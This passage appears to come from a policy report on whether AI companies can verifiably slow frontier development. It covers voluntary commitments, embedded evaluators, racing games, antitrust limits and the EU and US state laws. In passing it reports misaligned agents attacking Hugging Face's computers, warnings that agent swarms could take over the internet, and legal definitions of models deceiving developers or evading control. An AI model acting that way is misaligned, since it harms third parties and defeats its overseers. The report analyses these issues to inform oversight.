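OpenAI's pauses are easier to believe because they followed incidents that outsiders could partly verify. But they are weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back when nothing has gone wrong, because a company whose agents have just attacked a stranger's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them. Anthropic's six-week delay would be better evidence of a willingness to slow down for safety alone, if someone could confirm it.

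### The promises of 2023

Researchers have had longer to examine the eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

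Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched the documents that each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator those documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

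The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%.

The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7% each, which limits the average across all 16 to 20.8%.

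These scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons to keep the details secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. A zero means that they found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke a promise.

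The method can also overstate a company's record. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, and many got their points automatically.

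Some of the promises were too vague to test. Companies promised to "advance" privacy, for instance, but set no standard for how much. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, perhaps in a report six months later. In that report, the company would also need to explain what it changed because of the promise, since it could keep a promise by doing what it had already planned to do.

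### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's, could check claims that companies do not want to prove in public. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work.

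CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings without prior approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the nature of any removal and say whether it thinks it was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

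Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and that banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He is surely right that six people can't review everything, but they could check a few specific claims, such as when a training run began or whether anyone used a new model during its 14-day wait.

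Mowshowitz argues that companies are doing something useful but have not given all the access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. An earlier METR project at Anthropic illustrates the problem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

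Readers cannot fully check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also pointed out that this study began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them, so its redactions do not prove that Anthropic has broken the new agreement.

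Even so, the project showed why inside access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

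The difference matters because Anthropic's scaling policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's estimate is uncertain enough to allow disagreement. But Anthropic both sets the threshold and reports whether it has crossed it. The public learned how close the company's own estimate was only because an outsider had read the private version.

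### Mythos 5.1 and the UK's testers

A company can also withhold a model from outside testers. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access, although comparable US organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

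The report is credible but unconfirmed. It relies on people familiar with the matter, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), and TNW did not verify it independently. When journalists asked the British government about it, a spokesperson did not deny it and said the institute continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic". Anthropic had not explained the decision. The decision may have been a single exception, since the institute had tested an earlier Mythos model in April and OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before public release.

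Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity overall than its US counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should require independent testing. The METR team at Anthropic also depends on the company's invitation to work there.

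## Can rival companies agree to slow down without a law?

Rival companies can agree to share safety research or let in outside evaluators without a new law. Agreeing to slow down is harder, because each company may gain by breaking the agreement and because US antitrust law restricts deals in which competitors promise to produce less.

### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, with company A's payoff first.

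| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose rival companies A and B each choose whether to race or slow down, and a higher score means a better outcome for that company. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company would still gain by breaking the promise.

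A penalty can solve it. Suppose a company that races has a probability q of being found out and then loses F. Its expected loss is qF, so racing is worth 4 − qF if the rival slows down and 1 − qF if the rival races. Slowing down is worth 3 and 0 in those two cases, so it becomes the better choice in both when:

qF > 1

If inspectors catch a racing company one time in four (q = 0.25), the penalty must exceed 4, which is as much as a company can gain by racing alone. If they catch it nine times in ten, a penalty of a little over 1.1 is enough. Companies that cannot impose heavy penalties on each other can therefore compensate with better inspection, but even perfect inspection will not deter racing if the penalty is below 1.

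If there is no penalty but the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, neither company wants to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep. If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and only 2 by racing. If B races, A still does better by racing, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which trust alone can sustain an agreement. With these payoffs, a company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

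### Which game are the companies in?

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would behave this way, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma also has a reason to make this statement, because it gains if its rivals believe it and slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

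The payoffs also depend on how dangerous each company thinks racing is. Suppose that racing alone is worth 4 if it goes well, but that it could end in a disaster worth −96 to the company. A 1% chance of disaster lowers the expected payoff to 3, and a 2% chance lowers it to 2:

0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 96 = 2

A company that puts the risk at 2% is then in an assurance game, while a company that thinks the danger is imaginary is in a prisoner's dilemma. The sceptical company will race whatever the worried one does. The worried company will expect this and race as well, because a disaster caused by its rival would hurt it anyway. One sceptical company can therefore cause the collapse of an agreement that all the others would have kept.

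Real companies also face each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company slows down until the other races, and then races in every later round. With the original payoffs, breaking the agreement brings 4 once and 1 in each later round, while keeping it brings 3 every time. Keeping it is the better choice if a company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But if a company can race secretly for 12 rounds before its rival notices, that threshold rises from a third to about 91%. Dasdan notes that repeated play sustains cooperation only if the players are patient, can see what the others do and expect the game to continue, and he argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. Embedded evaluators could make rivals' conduct easier to see, but they would not help with a company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead,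 because such a company has little reason to care about later rounds.

Companies may not need to trust each other to accept short delays and cheap safeguards, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work in 2026 while the other carried on. A slowdown of a year or more looks much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because the reward for racing while others held back would be far larger and a company could hide a training run or a better algorithm for months.

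### How a race reduces safety

The two-company game offers only two choices, but a real developer can also race while taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice with n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

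Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

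se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take every precaution if μ is at least e × n. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

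| Teams and enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these cases, disaster is more likely when there are more teams or greater enmity between them. It is also more likely when every team knows everyone's capability, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. The leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. For example, if enmity (e) is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of just 0.2, because the second team would overtake it if it were more careful.

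The percentages are not forecasts, since the model assumes a single race with one winner and teams that all know how much danger they are adding. The result about knowledge still matters for any agreement between AI companies. An evaluator who tells rivals how capable a company's next model is may make them race harder, and a published perplexity score could have the same effect. Telling rivals only whether the company has kept its promise raises q without giving them that reason to race. Complete secrecy would not be better because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, it makes trust and agreement harder to build.

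### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In what he calls a "race to the top," a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and uses market forces to make rivals adopt it. His November essay gives hiring as an example. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the press.

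In the two-company game, a company that raced would lose staff and customers, which would lower its payoff from racing. If this loss exceeded 1, slowing down would become the better choice even without a fine. There is little evidence for an effect that large. The account of recruits comes from Amodei himself, and it concerns practices that a rival can copy fairly easily. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, for example, but an evaluator burdens a company much less than a year's delay. Anthropic's pledge to pause was much more demanding, and Anthropic dropped it in February.

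Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, because leading the field gives a company more influence over others but also speeds the field up. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests the problem is worse, since a close rival gives the leader a reason to cut its own precautions.

### From an open letter to a plan for pausing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts this episode and attributes the failure to a lack of trust, because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

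Some companies may also have seen no benefit in a pause. In his September essay, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or other dangerous behaviour. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A company that thinks a pause is useless will refuse it even if it trusts its rivals.

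The letter asked companies to pause regardless of what their models could do. Later in 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed pausing only when a test reveals a sufficiently dangerous capability. A developer whose model fails the tests would stop training and releasing it and notify the other developers. All of them would then pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use and hold back related research papers. They would resume only after someone had analysed the danger and the developers had met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

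- Voluntary pausing, in which each developer decides for itself under public pressure.
- A pausing agreement, in which developers promise one another to pause under certain conditions.
- A shared auditor, who tests the models of several developers, all of whom agree to pause if any model fails.
- A legal duty to run the tests and to pause if they reveal a dangerous capability.

If a developer keeps building during a voluntary pause, the only penalty is bad publicity. A shared auditor would raise the chance of catching the developer, and a legal duty to pause could add a substantial penalty.

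Events in 2026 show how difficult the details of coordinated pausing would be. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on the day Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Under coordinated pausing, Anthropic might have had to withhold its model, depending on whether it was "similar" to Astra. Alaga and Schuett don't define that term or the level of danger that should trigger a pause. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but it doesn't establish how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause.

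Anthropic listed similar requirements in its June 2026 essay. According to Felstead, the company wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The developers would also have to agree on what starts and ends a pause and who judges disputes. In July, employees of AI companies wrote an open letter on the subject, and Amodei's September essay links to it at the phrase "pacing the frontier".

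### The September essay and the replies

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been speeding up AI research considerably since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

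His plan began with embedded evaluators, whom he wanted partly because they could verify later promises to slow down. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that the companies could limit their training compute, the kind of training runs they carry out, and their use of AI to improve AI. His last step was coordination with authoritarian governments, which depends on states more than on companies.

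Altman replied that he agreed with the need to pace the frontier, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. Musk, for example, proposed no specific policy. Such statements are useful in an assurance game because they make each company more confident that the others will slow down, but they change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

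*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes a passage in which Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace development, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime because "passing laws can take time".

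The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, and some of them have embarrassed Anthropic. But OpenAI and Google would have to trust METR's word that Anthropic had slowed down, and they might prefer an evaluator without such ties.

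### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four things each company promised to do:

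- Run robust internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including controls against unintended hacking.
- Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
- Bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now, the accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

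If the auditors do their job well, the accord will make it easier to find out what happens inside each company. But it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe one method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's audit may be much stricter than another's. More importantly for a slowdown, none of the four promises limits how fast a company may train or improve its models, so a company could keep them all without slowing down.

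### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own does not violate it, because the section applies only to agreements. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pauses therefore raised little antitrust risk. If the two companies had promised each other to delay, a court would have had to decide what kind of agreement they had made.

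An agreement between competitors to limit what they produce or develop is an output restriction. Fewer products reach the market, and customers may pay more or wait longer for better ones. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price-fixing and plain output restrictions, as illegal per se, which means they condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that hardly any safety argument could save an agreement to slow AI development if a court classed it as a plain output restriction.

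The rule of reason might not protect such an agreement either. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In its view, Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a defendant could not argue that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mainly on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on the question.

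Felstead compares the antitrust risk of different versions of coordinated pausing. Voluntary pausing raises little concern. A formal pausing agreement is the riskiest, because the companies commit to supplying less. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. A plaintiff would use the same features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, notification, inspection and penalties, to prove an illegal agreement.

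Antitrust law can turn an assurance game, in which each company prefers to slow down if its rival does, back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers to race whatever its rival does. Suppose that racing while its rival slows down is worth 2 to a company and slowing down together is worth 3, but that companies which slow down together face an expected legal cost of more than 1. Slowing down together is then worth less than 2, so racing is again the better choice. The legal cost could be large because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue even if the federal government does not, so a promise of leniency from Washington would not fully protect the companies. The president's approval of a deal would not be enough by itself either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing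 scheme gave the companies no immunity.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies that do research together some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge a genuine joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the federal antitrust authorities in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not three times that amount. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could use the Act for joint research on how to monitor models. However, it generally does not cover an agreement that restricts the members' other research, unless they need the restriction to protect confidential information, so it probably would not cover a promise to slow down their own work on more capable models.

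Anthropic and OpenAI appear to disagree about whether AI companies need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for one, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been talking about safety for several weeks. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several antitrust experts agreed with Lehane, citing an earlier official statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity. Lehane is probably right about most exchanges of safety information, but Amodei is right that an agreement on the pace of development would need more protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal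 regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

### The objection to an exemption

Andrew Ferguson opposed the idea on 15 September. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with each other.

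Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes a similar complaint in the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He objects that a handful of powerful companies from one country would set the standards and the speed for everyone. Gomez competes with those companies, but that doesn't weaken his objection.

Ferguson's argument is strongest against the two requests combined. If the leading companies agreed to slow only themselves down, smaller rivals could catch up, which is the opposite of a barrier to entry. The leaders would therefore want rules that slow the smaller companies too, and expensive rules would hurt those companies most. An exemption could reduce this danger by covering only models above a high capability threshold, banning any discussion of prices or customers, and expiring after a year or two unless the authorities renewed it.

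Short of an exemption, the antitrust authorities could issue guidance on agreements to pause. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants them to explain when a court should judge a pausing agreement by the rule of reason. Guidance would not bind courts or private plaintiffs. He considers a statute the cleanest solution, because a company that stops training when the law requires it to is not conspiring with anyone, but he also thinks it is the least likely in the near term.

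### Can the FTC enforce a public promise?

The FTC Act also forbids deceptive practices in commerce, so some voluntary promises may have legal force. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that because the companies made the White House commitments in public, the FTC could take action against any that break them. To show deception, the agency generally has to prove that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that it mattered to their choices.

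A specific claim about the present is the easiest to enforce. If a company told customers that an outside auditor was checking its controls when it had hired none, the FTC would have a good case, provided that customers cared about the audit. Anthropic's promise of a 14-day waiting period is specific enough to test, but the FTC would find it harder to show that the promise influenced people who subscribe to a chatbot. A promise of "robust" controls is even harder to enforce because the accord sets no standard for robustness. The Cato Institute asks who would decide what the word means, and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action.

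The penalty for a first offence is usually small. The FTC normally obtains an order that forbids the company from repeating the deception, and can seek fines if it does. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating a 2012 order about users' privacy. An AI company would probably have to deceive the public twice before it faced a fine like that, and a single frontier model might be worth more to it than the fine.

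Deception law also leaves a company free to change its mind. If it openly withdraws a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, it has misled nobody about what it will do next. The FTC could punish a company for secretly racing after promising customers to slow down, but could not use the same law to make the company promise anything. A company that fears enforcement may also make vaguer promises, or none.

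## What do current laws forbid?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom limits how capable a model a company may train. The laws written for frontier models mainly require developers to assess dangers, publish their plans for dealing with them and report accidents. European officials can also take a model off the market, but officials can do much less about a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

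### The European Union

The EU's AI Act remains "the world's most comprehensive AI-specific legislation", according to Mondaq. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate other models with similar capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a model before its training ends.

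Article 55 requires the developer to test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

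These powers clearly allow the Commission to stop a release in Europe, but probably not a training run. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 covers risks that arise from development, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main pretraining run. The Commission could perhaps punish careless training once the model was on the market, but the Act gives it no express power to halt the run.

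The Act is also unclear about internal use. Its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A court would have to decide whether those duties apply to a model that its developer never sells.

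Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories set their own limit on acceptable risk and promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks stay within that limit. A signatory can later loosen its limit, but it must still meet Article 55, and the Commission can find its safeguards inadequate.

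### The bill that California's governor vetoed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely.

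SB 1047 would also have prohibited a developer from releasing the model, or using it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, whether it involved training, internal use or release. The bill set no limit on how capable a model could be.

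Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people would use a model in high-risk settings. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*, an analysis of the bill that followed, quotes him as wanting a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

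Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put their recommendations into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protection and its plan for a public computing cluster, but replaced the safety protocol with a published framework. It left out the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. To meet opponents' concerns, supporters also amended the bill in the legislature to remove independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and to raise the revenue threshold for its main duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

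Newsom's objection about size applies equally to the law he signed. SB 53 has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue threshold exempts still more developers from the main duties. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in RL. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Such a company must:

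- Publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and comply with it.
- Publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

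A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The law does not let officials stop a training run, order a company to stop using a model or block a release. But the summaries on internal use give the state some information about models the public may never have heard of.

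SB 53's revenue threshold could exempt the kind of developer the state should worry about most. A company that sold nothing and used each model only to build the next might raise billions from investors and still have little revenue. It would have to report incidents, but it would not face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Nobody is known to have died in the July attack on Hugging Face, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

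### When a promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety promises legally binding. If a developer promises in its framework to test every model for hacking ability and then skips the test, it breaks the law even if no harm follows. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who handle safety risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company must not retaliate against them.

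The company can still rewrite the framework. Suppose the company has promised in its framework to pause training any model that reaches a certain level of hacking ability until security improves, and a model reaches that level halfway through a run. If the company continues, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million, one twenty-thousandth of the $20 billion the company in the earlier example expected from its run. It can avoid violating the framework by deleting the promise before it continues. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, by which time the run may be over.

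Where the company makes the promise also matters. Anthropic's pledge to pause was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company has a separate framework for complying with SB 53. The law obliges Anthropic to follow that framework, which probably does not include promises made only in the voluntary policy. A false statement about such a promise could still be illegal.

### New York and Illinois

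New York's RAISE Act, which will take effect on 1 January 2027, does not prohibit large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 included that prohibition, but amendments removed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also has no audits or whistleblower protections, and has lower fines than first proposed.

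The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 closely and has the same thresholds. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can require further disclosures.

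One section bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, plus any other information the office requires. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the law doesn't authorise the office to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that trains a frontier model without filing a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid fees.

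Illinois will introduce almost the same filing requirement on the same day. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds, 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties as New York's law. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it from 1 January 2028.

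In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Attorneys general can also use older business laws to ask a court to stop unlawful conduct. Nobody has tested whether a court would stop a training run under those laws. A company whose only violation was failing to file a form could end the case by filing it.

### Compulsory audits

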